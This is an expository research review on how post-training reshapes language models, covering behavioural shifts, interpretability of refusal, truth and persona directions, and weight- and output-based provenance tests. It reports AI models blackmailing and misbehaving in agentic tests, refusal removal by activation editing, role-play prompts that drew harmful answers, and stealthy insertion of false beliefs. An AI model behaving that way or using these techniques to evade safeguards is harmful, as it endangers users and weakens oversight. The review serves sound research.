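The table shows that SFT, preference training and training on documents can each shift behaviour by tens of points, and that DPO's effect ranged from 2 points to 53 depending on the preference pairs. The content of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the type of training. The methods can't be ranked from this table, because a ten-point change in neutrality on immigration isn't equivalent to a ten-point change in blackmail.

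The prompt can matter as much as training. Murthy and colleagues found that telling commercial chatbots to be informative or kind shifted their choices more than the same instructions shift people's. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. These tests measure how a model acts in one role, and it may act differently in another.

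### Whether post-training is a removable layer over a neutral core

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues that the base model is not neutral, because pretraining text already carries the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. Lin also argues that SFT and RLHF change the same weights that store the model's knowledge and skills, so post-training is not the removable filter it is popularly thought to be.

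The experiments support Lin's claim that base models aren't neutral. Changing about 1% of the pretraining data produced base models that differed by up to 42 points on the same questions, and Gemini's and Olmo's base models responded differently to the same SFT. But a base model doesn't have one fixed set of values, because it can continue a text in the voice of many different characters. Tice and colleagues therefore define its "alignment prior" as a distribution over behaviours for a given character. Post-training makes one character much more likely.

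Some trained behaviours can be removed without much damage to the rest of the model. Researchers can suppress refusals by changing a single direction in a model's activations, and Lin notes that others have retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions it used to refuse while keeping its ability to reason. Ji and colleagues (2025), cited by Tice and colleagues, found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. If so, the effects of post-training are in some respects less stable than those of pretraining.

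These cases still don't fit the idea that post-training is a filter over the base model. Retraining a model to stop refusing adds another stage of training and doesn't restore the base. Going back to the base model's weights is the only exact way to remove post-training, and it also removes the ability to hold a conversation. Models also don't always revert. The model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary data.

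The filter idea is most accurate in situations that post-training didn't cover. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat, and Kutasov and colleagues believe that when the model worked as an agent with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Their evidence is indirect, but the model's bad behaviour decreased both when they trained it on documents that changed those expectations and when they added better SFT examples. Even after such training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the released Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

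## Inside the network: which representations carry over from the base model

Two models can produce the same answer through different internal processes, so researchers also compare their activations. In the models tested so far, the patterns that track facts and truth carry over from the base model almost unchanged, while the pattern that triggers refusals mostly doesn't. Many of these comparisons use finished chat models, which combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

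### Three ways to compare activations

The activation at one layer and one token is a list of numbers, often several thousand, which we can picture as a point in a space. To find the direction that tracks a property such as truth, researchers run the model on true and false statements and subtract one average from the other:

$$t = \frac{1}{N_{\text{true}}}\sum_{s\ \text{true}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{false}}}\sum_{s\ \text{false}} h(s),$$

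where $h(s)$ is the activation for statement $s$. A probe classifies new statements by how far their activations lie along $t$. Steering adds a multiple of $t$ to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. If the base model's direction does both jobs in the trained model as well as the trained model's own direction does, the pattern has survived. Researchers also report the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles.

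In activation patching, a researcher saves the activation at one layer and token while running a model on one text, then pastes it into the same place while running the model on a second text. If the answer changes, the activation carried information that the answer depends on. The saved activation can also come from a different model if the layers are the same size, as they usually are in a base model and its derivatives.

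Both methods require the researcher to choose a property or location in advance. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for differences without being told what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of both models from one dictionary of features:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

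Each feature has the same strength $f_j$ in both models, but each model has its own direction $d_j$ for it. The constants $b$ account for the average activation. If the base model's $d_j$ shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the official Instruct versions and with versions post-trained only with SFT. The Llama SFT model came from the Allen Institute, and Meta's Instruct model was not built from it, so differences between the two don't isolate the effect of DPO.

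To locate facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the answer towards "TRUE". The maps of these effects for the Llama base model and its two trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The correlations for Mistral were nearly as high, except in one case where the SFT model could hardly do the task.

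These correlations are less impressive than they look. Most pairs differ only in the subject, so in any model, the difference has to enter at the subject's tokens and affect the answer at the last token. Comparing two unrelated models would show how much of the correlation comes from this. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1. Even so, individual locations differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

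Patching activations between models is a better test of whether representations survive. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the trained models, but activations from the trained models often failed in the base model. Evidently, the trained models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

The evidence on truth is stronger. When tested on the Llama Instruct model, a probe built from that model's own activations classified 92.7% of statements correctly, averaged over six datasets, and a probe built from the base model's activations classified 93.2%. Steering the Instruct model with its own truth direction scored an average of 0.76 on a scale where 1 means completely reversing the model's judgement, and steering it with the base model's direction scored 0.78.

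Refusal is different. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused when the researchers removed a refusal direction from the activations, and of harmless requests refused when they added one.

| Trained model | Harmful: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
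| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In the Llama and Gemma Instruct models, the base model's refusal direction had little effect, and in Llama it was also nearly at right angles to the trained models' directions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, which also matters for provenance tests that compare refusal vectors. In Qwen, however, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as far as removing the trained model's own direction, although Du and colleagues count Qwen as further support. Refusal therefore doesn't change to the same extent in every model.

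Refusal directions transfer better from instruction-tuned models to base models than the other way around. Earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, which Du and colleagues cite, found that refusal directions from instruction-tuned models could steer their base models. The Llama base model also refused 21% of the harmful requests without any intervention, so refusal didn't come entirely from post-training.

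To study confidence, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which make a model's predictions more or less spread out while hardly affecting which token is most likely. They picked ten such neurons in the last layer of each model. In five comparisons of a base and a trained model, eight to ten of the neurons were the same, and their weights had hardly changed. They conclude that these neurons can't explain why trained models differ from their bases in confidence. That goes slightly too far, because they compared only the neurons' output weights, and the same neuron could be more active after training.

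### Toxicity after DPO

A well-known early study looked at what happens inside a model when DPO suppresses a behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. They focused on the network's MLP layers, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i.$$

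The vectors $v_i$ are part of the model's weights, while the numbers $m_i(x)$ depend on the text and determine how strongly each vector contributes. Some vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for toxicity, and they raised the probability of insults and swear words.

DPO reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed (the cosine similarity between them before and after DPO was above 0.99), but the prompts activated them less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had made many small changes in earlier layers, which together steered the activations away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors. When they altered a few weights connected to those vectors, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

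The survival of the vectors is well supported, but the explanation of how DPO worked is incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation by patching each model as it was before DPO, setting the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, the patch should reproduce most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

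The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxicity direction while the others moved towards it, and the net effect was to reduce toxicity. Patching all the neurons that had moved away reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. This result is less informative than it sounds because Yang and colleagues left out the neurons that had moved towards the toxicity direction, which counteracted the reduction under DPO.

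The two studies are compatible, because strengthening the toxic vectors can make a model toxic even if DPO mostly reduced toxicity by other means. The restored toxicity shows that the model still contained everything needed to produce toxic text. It doesn't show which change had suppressed that text, or that an ordinary prompt would bring it back.

### Shared features and apparently new ones

Researchers can use crosscoders to count the features that chat training adds. For *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They called a feature chat-only if its direction in the base model was at most a fifth as long as in the chat model, and shared if the two lengths were within 20% of each other. With the original crosscoder training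 method, 73% of features were shared and 3,176 (4%) were chat-only.

Most of those chat-only features turned out to exist in the base model as well. The original method penalises features according to

$$\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

which keeps the number of active features small but causes two errors. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, although the feature is still present. The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. As one shared feature it costs $1 + 1 = 2$. As a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with identical directions, it also costs $1 + 1 = 2$, so nothing in the penalty favours the correct description.

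Minder and colleagues detected these errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. They also trained crosscoders with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token on average. One shared feature counts less toward that limit than two separate ones. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models.

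| Starting model and training | New features, original method | Share that were false | New features, BatchTopK | Number that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further RL on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

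With the better method, 85% of the features in the Gemma pair were shared and only 0.2% were chat-only. The chat-only features include several triggers for refusal, one that responds to questions about the model's own feelings, and one that responds when the user says something false.

A small number of chat-specific features can have a large effect. To measure this, the team took the 3,176 most chat-specific features from the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens measured, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. The gap was more than three times as large over those tokens as over whole answers, which is consistent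 with the comparisons of token probabilities.

Much of the difference between the two models also occurs at the special tokens of the chat template. About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to these tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at these tokens worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

Even so, a crosscoder can't show how many features post-training created because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model now uses on different texts. In their original crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction, and in most pairs the two features responded mainly to different texts. The crosscoder also misses part of the difference between the models. Over full answers, the part of the activations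 it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured.

### The assistant before post-training

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of the many characters a base model can imitate. If so, something like the assistant should already be visible in a base model's activations.

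In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, such as consultants and ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. The main axis of variation among these averages ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers and analysts, and the models' default persona was close to the professional end. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all the characters.

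They then took this axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Therapists and consultants appeared more often in the steered completions, and religious purposes appeared less often. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and later becomes associated with being an AI.

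They also found almost the same axes of variation in Gemma's base model when it processed text that the chat model had written in character. This is weaker evidence, because any model that understands the text should distinguish a pirate from a consultant, whether or not it would write either character the way the chat model does.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such directions appear during pretraining. At 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, they extracted directions for four traits: malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Since a base model doesn't follow instructions, they described a character called Alex and let the model continue the story. Directions that could steer the model appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens, although the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining.

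Directions from these early checkpoints could also steer the finished Instruct model. SFT weakened only steering towards rudeness, DPO weakened steering towards malice and sycophancy, and RLVR made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

That conclusion is too simple. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, or an angle of about 73 degrees. They are far closer than two random directions would be in such a large space, but they aren't the same. Steering evidently works even when the direction is well off, so its success shows that two models' representations are related but doesn't prove that training left them unchanged. The experiment also covers only four chosen traits, and Olmo's assistant may have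 others with no counterpart in the base model.

### Whether a surviving direction means that the behaviour can return

A direction that persists after further training suggests that a suppressed behaviour could come back, but the usual tools, probing and steering, test this only indirectly. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it when it answers. Steering shows that adding a direction to the activations is enough to produce a behaviour, even if no normal input would change the activations that way.

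The effect of steering also depends on the model being steered. Adding the base Llama model's refusal direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and the SFT model refuse 85%. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may simply be more inclined to refuse, so that almost any push in roughly the right direction would make it refuse.

Removing a direction has a similar limitation. Removing the SFT model's own refusal direction still left it refusing 79% of harmful requests, so a model can keep a behaviour after losing a direction that is sufficient to cause it. For the same reason, if a base model's direction fails to work in a trained model, the trained model may still have some of what the base model used for that behaviour.

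Better evidence comes from tests that used ordinary text and did not edit the activations. Lu and colleagues prompted chat models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the request. Even without an attack, long conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature moved the models away from the assistant end of the axis, while help with code and writing mostly kept them in place.

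The team then limited how far the activations could drift from the assistant's usual position on the axis. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% with little or no loss on four tests of ability. The position on the axis therefore affects behaviour. But a harmful answer from a chat model playing a villain may not be what its base model would have written, because post-training also makes a model better at following instructions, including instructions to play a villain.

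### Traces of narrow training, and continued pretraining

Further training can also leave its own mark on the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and the model it was trained from on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. When they translated this average into words, many of them concerned the subject of the training.

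The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which identified the general aim of the training in 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only question the models managed 39%, even with 50 exchanges. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the narrowly trained model with the original base model instead of the chat model. The narrow training was therefore still detectable among the changes from broad chat training, which itself left little or no readable trace.

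The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training text concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking all the time. Adding one web page for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Slocum and colleagues used this equal mixture when they inserted false beliefs, so a model can learn a false claim without such an obvious trace. In some models, however, the web pages also weakened the belief.

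There is little comparable evidence on continued pretraining. Twenty of the 33 models learned to predict synthetic documents, the same objective as continued pretraining, but they started as chat models and each set of documents concerned a single false claim. The medical version of Gemma is also a close case, and the better crosscoder found no new features in it, but it too started from a chat model. Neither case resembles a base model trained on billions of tokens in a new language or field. Replaying old text should weaken any constant trace of the new material, as the web pages did. But a new language might require features the base model lacks, and none of these experiments tests that.

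## Tests on weights and activations that show one model was built on another

Anyone who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether the models share an origin, even if one was later trained on hundreds of billions more tokens. The best tests rely on the order of a network's internal units, which is random at the start of training and hardly ever changes afterward. Activations are less reliable evidence, because models trained separately on similar text come to process it in similar ways.

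### Why a random start leaves a mark

Before pretraining, a program fills the weight matrices with random numbers. In Llama and most other recent models, each MLP layer then computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big),$$

where $G$, $U$ and $D$ are weight matrices, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Unit $i$ consists of row $i$ of $G$, row $i$ of $U$ and column $i$ of $D$. Reordering whole units leaves the layer's output the same, so a unit's number has no meaning, and only the random start determines which unit gets which number.

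Training doesn't favour any position either. Each step slightly adjusts every unit's current weights, and nothing makes two units swap positions. Unit 5,000 of a chat model therefore still resembles unit 5,000 of its base model, but it has no special resemblance to unit 5,000 of an unrelated model. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale with classifiers trained on data from different periods. Their raw weights grouped by random seed, the number that determines the random starting weights, rather than by period.

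### The permutation test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that models A and B started from independent random weights. The test has five steps:

1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's units at random, keeping the parts of each unit together so that A's outputs don't change.
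3. Measure the similarity to B again.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the measurement $T$ times, and count the number $c$ of shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A.
5. Compute the p-value, $p = \frac{1+c}{T+1}$.

If the models are unrelated, A's original order is one more random order, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the $T+1$ versions. If B descends from A, the original order matches B far better than any shuffled one.

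The p-value is exact as long as shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. Standard optimisers such as Adam meet this condition whatever the training data, although a learning rate that depended on a unit's position would violate it. The test requires no assumptions about B's training, so a company that knows its own training procedure can test anyone else's model.

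The shuffled copies also provide a scale for judging how similar two models are. Earlier research found that the raw distance between two models' weights was an unreliable sign that they were related, because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. Comparing each distance with the distances for shuffled copies of the same model appears to solve this problem.

The method's weakness is that the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Zhu and colleagues used only 99, since each shuffle requires another comparison of billions of weights. With $T = 99$, the p-value can't fall below $1/100$, even if no shuffled copy comes close to the original. A p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles. A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence when there are many candidates, because among 141 unrelated pairs we would expect one or two to reach it by chance.

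### Matching units instead of shuffling them

A faster version compares every unit in A with every unit in B and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If the models are related, most units match the unit with the same number. If they aren't, the matching is a random permutation. The Spearman rank correlation measures how close the matching comes to pairing equal numbers:

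$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(i-\pi(i)\big)^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the number of the unit in B that matches unit $i$ in A. With five units, if the first three match their own numbers and the last two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and $r = 0.9$.

The distribution of $r$ for random permutations is known, so the test needs no shuffles and its p-value has no floor. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units. With that many, a random matching almost always gives a correlation within 0.03 of zero, and a correlation of only 0.1 would have a p-value of about $10^{-33}$.

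Each layer has its own random order, so the layers provide independent p-values, which Fisher's method combines. If each of a model's 32 layers gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be less than one in 50 million.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) also derives p-values from weights, but it assumes that the best alignment between two unrelated models is a uniformly random rotation. This is a stronger assumption than the permutation test's, which is only that the training procedure is symmetric.

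### Results on Llama models and Miqu-70B

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. In 69 of the pairs, the two models shared an ancestor. Unit matching gave each of these a p-value below $10^{-307}$, about the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can hold. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models. Comparing outputs worked less well. For example, Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer to those of Llama 1, which was trained independently, than to those of Code Llama, which was built on Llama 2.

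The hardest case was Llemma, a mathematical model that Zhu and colleagues describe as having trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's training. That figure evidently includes the 500 billion tokens used to turn Llama 2 into Code Llama, the model Llemma's developers started from. A later paper gives the total as 700 billion. Llemma's own continued pretraining therefore accounts for 200 to 250 billion tokens, but the comparison with Llama 2 covers both stages.

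To check that the test doesn't link models merely because they learned from the same text, the team trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on the same data, using different random starts and data orders. At four checkpoints, the p-values for the permutation and matching tests ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce. The last checkpoint came after only 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal pretraining run, but there is no theoretical reason to expect false alarms later.

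Unit matching also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value below $10^{-307}$. The p-values for two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, were 0.57 and 0.54. The test can't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. For Miqu, the history of the two models shows which came first.

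### Models of different sizes

If a developer prunes a model, removing some of its units or layers to make it smaller, its unit numbers no longer correspond to the original's. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues run both models on the same text and match their units twice, once by the values in $Gx$ and once by the values in $Ux$. Each unit in a derived model inherits its rows of $G$ and $U$ from the same original unit, so the two matchings should agree even if the unit's number has changed. In unrelated models, they should agree only by chance.

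This double matching can trace individual layers. Meta had said that it pruned Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. The 28 layers matched, in order, all the layers of the larger model except 11, 17, 23 and 29. A pair of layers counted as a match only if its score was below 0.0001, so we would expect 0.09 false matches among the 896 possible pairs. The retained units came from all over the original layers. The embedding and several attention matrices of the hybrid model StripedHyena-Nous-7B also matched those of Mistral 7B, but some of the hybrid's other weights did not.

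With double matching, the score is no longer guaranteed to be a valid p-value. The scores of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. But this supports reading scores as p-values only within the range those pairs cover, so a score of $10^{-60}$ shouldn't be read as a probability.

The test may also respond to more than inherited units. GPT-2 has no separate $G$ and $U$ matrices, so for each model the team trained a substitute layer with these matrices to imitate one of the original layers, then compared the substitutes. GPT-2 and a model fine-tuned from it scored $3 \times 10^{-61}$. The substitutes didn't inherit their units from either model, so the match must come from what the original layers compute. Two separately trained models might therefore match if their layers computed nearly the same thing, although the unrelated pairs showed no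 sign of this.

### Similar activations

Several other methods compare the activations of two models on the same texts, which usually requires having both models' weights. One common method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), makes a table for each model showing how similar its activations are for every pair of texts, then measures how closely the two tables agree. The models can differ in width because the size of each table depends only on the number of texts.

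*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with this. The first is that the usual formula gives high scores even to random numbers when there are few texts and many dimensions. Random activations for different texts are then almost at right angles, so each table has large values on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and the tables look alike. With $n$ texts and $d$ dimensions, the score is about $d/(d+n)$. For 200 texts and 8,192 dimensions that is 0.976, which the team also measured. A corrected formula gave 0.001.

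Unrelated models still score high after the correction because their activations really are similar. Seven pretrained models from different families or generations scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with each other, compared with an average of 0.46 for the same architectures before training. Qwen3-1.7B's base version scored higher with the separately pretrained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own Instruct version (0.674). In a larger test at the usual cut-off of 0.5, REEF, a well-known method based on CKA, classified every pair as related, including all 672 unrelated pairs.

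A different cut-off would help, but it couldn't separate overlapping scores. *FNF* (2026), which Tang's team didn't test, compares which groups of neurons respond together. This method also works for models of different widths.

### Computation paths

Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the activations change from layer to layer. If $h^{(l)}$ is the activation on entering layer $l$, they compute the relative size of that layer's change,

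$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\|h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|},$$

how much $\rho$ differs from its value in the previous layer, and how far the activation has moved since the first layer. They take these three numbers at every layer for 200 texts, subtract the average over the texts, and measure the cosine similarity between two models at matching depths. Among 56 models from seven families, this method correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs with a cut-off of 0.5.

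The table compares several methods on models descended from Llama 2 7B. The first three measures are similarities from Tang and colleagues, and the last column gives p-values for traces of the random seed.

| Model | Further tokens | Weights | Activations (CKA) | Computation paths | Seed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.998 | > 0.999 | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | 10⁻⁹⁶ |
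| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.995 | > 0.999 | 0.002 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.998 | > 0.999 | not tested |
| Average of unrelated pairs | – | 0.034 | 0.728 | 0.248 | – |

A weight similarity of 0.508 is still strong evidence that one model was built on the other, although Tang and colleagues treat the fall in similarity as a weakness. It is about 15 times the average for unrelated models, yet it barely passes a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Unit matching uses this evidence, which is why it identified Llemma easily. Direct comparison of weights does fail after pruning, when the similarity falls to between 0.02 and 0.03, but computation paths still scored at least 0.88 in the pruned models.

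The results for computation paths are impressive, but the method gives no p-value, and the team didn't test it on models that differ only in their random initialization. One result may also be an error. A pruned Llama scored 0.910 against Llama 2 7B, but a version of it with further SFT scored 0.9996, and further training is unlikely to bring a pruned model that much closer to its original.

### Traces of the random seed

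In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) look for a mark of the random starting weights in the activations. They fed random tokens to untrained networks and found that some next tokens came up much more often than chance, the most common one 58.5 times as often. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the most common next token was 23,062 under one seed and 20,694 under another. The MLP layers push all activations slightly towards a common direction, which depends on the seed, and attention strengthens the effect by averaging over the text.

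A weak trace of this bias survives training. To detect it, the team runs two models on the same random inputs and picks the final-layer dimensions whose average values are unusually high in both. It then tests whether the two models' values on those dimensions are more correlated across the inputs than random numbers would be.

In small models, this method linked each of four random initializations to the model trained from it, but didn't link models with different seeds, even when they had trained on the same data in the same order. After continued pretraining on code, it still matched the descendant to its original model, and it didn't match an unrelated model trained on the same code. By contrast, the statistic used in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model failed to match the descendant trained on code and wrongly matched an unrelated model trained on children's stories.

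But long continued pretraining weakens the signal considerably. Code Llama's p-value of 0.002 is below the team's threshold of 0.01, but it would be poor evidence if an investigator compared Code Llama with hundreds of possible base models.

### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, identify a model's family by the direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. They compute this direction at each layer from 5,000 requests of each kind and combine the results from the middle 90% of layers. For all 76 models tested, which were derived from six families, the closest match was the right family.

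The direction was still recognisable after SFT. Its cosine similarity to the starting model's direction was between 0.68 and 0.93 after SFT and between 0.67 and 0.79 after merging with other models. Separately trained models had similarities within about 0.03 of zero. Two models altered to stop refusing still had similarities of about 0.5.

But all the starting models were already instruction-tuned. Post-training changed the refusal direction so much in Du and colleagues' Llama models that a refusal vector might fail to link a chat model to its own base. The method doesn't depend on refusal in particular, since any direction in one model should be unrelated to directions in a model with a different random start. The truth direction, which hardly changes in post-training, might work better for linking a chat model to its base.

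Xu and Sheng didn't test long continued pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, whose related pairs include base models and their official Instruct versions. Instruct versions often combine SFT with preference training or reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues used computation paths to identify all of these pairs as related.

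Reinforcement learning should interfere less with tests on the weights than SFT does, because it usually leaves more of the stored weights unchanged. Unit matching works even when SFT or continued pretraining has changed nearly every weight. The effect on refusal vectors is less clear, because preference training can directly target the behaviour they measure.

### Shared weights without shared behaviour

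A tiny p-value is strong evidence that two models share an origin, but it doesn't measure how much of the base model's behaviour remains. The evidence that Code Llama is related to Llama 2 is as strong as it is for a lightly tuned chatbot. Two models that started from the same random weights would also test as related, even if neither developer had used the other's trained model.

A model that starts from its own random weights and learns to copy another model's answers counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, however similar their answers are. The word "distilled" causes confusion because developers often start the student from an existing model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, started from Llama's weights and learned its way of reasoning from R1's answers. A test on its weights should link it to Llama, not to R1.

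Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also disguise its weights, and no test has yet proved robust to every such attempt. All of these methods require access to the suspect model's weights or activations, unlike tests such as the one in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which can work from the text a model writes.

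## Tests on answers alone that reveal the base model

Many companies let customers query a model without releasing its weights, so anyone who suspects that it was built from another developer's base model can examine only its answers. The strongest test compares those answers with the order of the base model's training data, but few developers publish that order. Without it, investigators have to judge by how similar the two models' answers are, and models can give similar answers just because they learned from the same text.

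### Traces of the training order

Developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, so a text's place in the run has nothing to do with its content. But a finished model gives slightly more probability to texts from late in training, because each new text weakens its memory of earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues built a test on this effect. (A palimpsest is a manuscript whose owner erased the old writing and wrote over it.)

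The base model's developer samples $n$ training texts and notes the step $t_i$ at which each text $x_i$ last appeared. The suspect model then gives each text a probability $\mu(x_i)$. The statistic is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists,

$$\rho = \text{Spearman}\big(\{\log\mu(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big).$$

If the suspect has no connection with that training run, $\rho$ should be close to zero whatever data the suspect learned from, because chance alone decided the order. Even a model that trained on the same texts in a different order counts as independent. To get a p-value, the developer converts $\rho$ into

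$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

which follows Student's t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom if the models are independent.

If the correlation is 0.01, $t$ is about 1 with 10,000 texts and the p-value is about 0.16, which is too weak to count as evidence. With a million texts, $t$ is about 10 and the p-value is near $10^{-23}$. The correlations in real models were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries.

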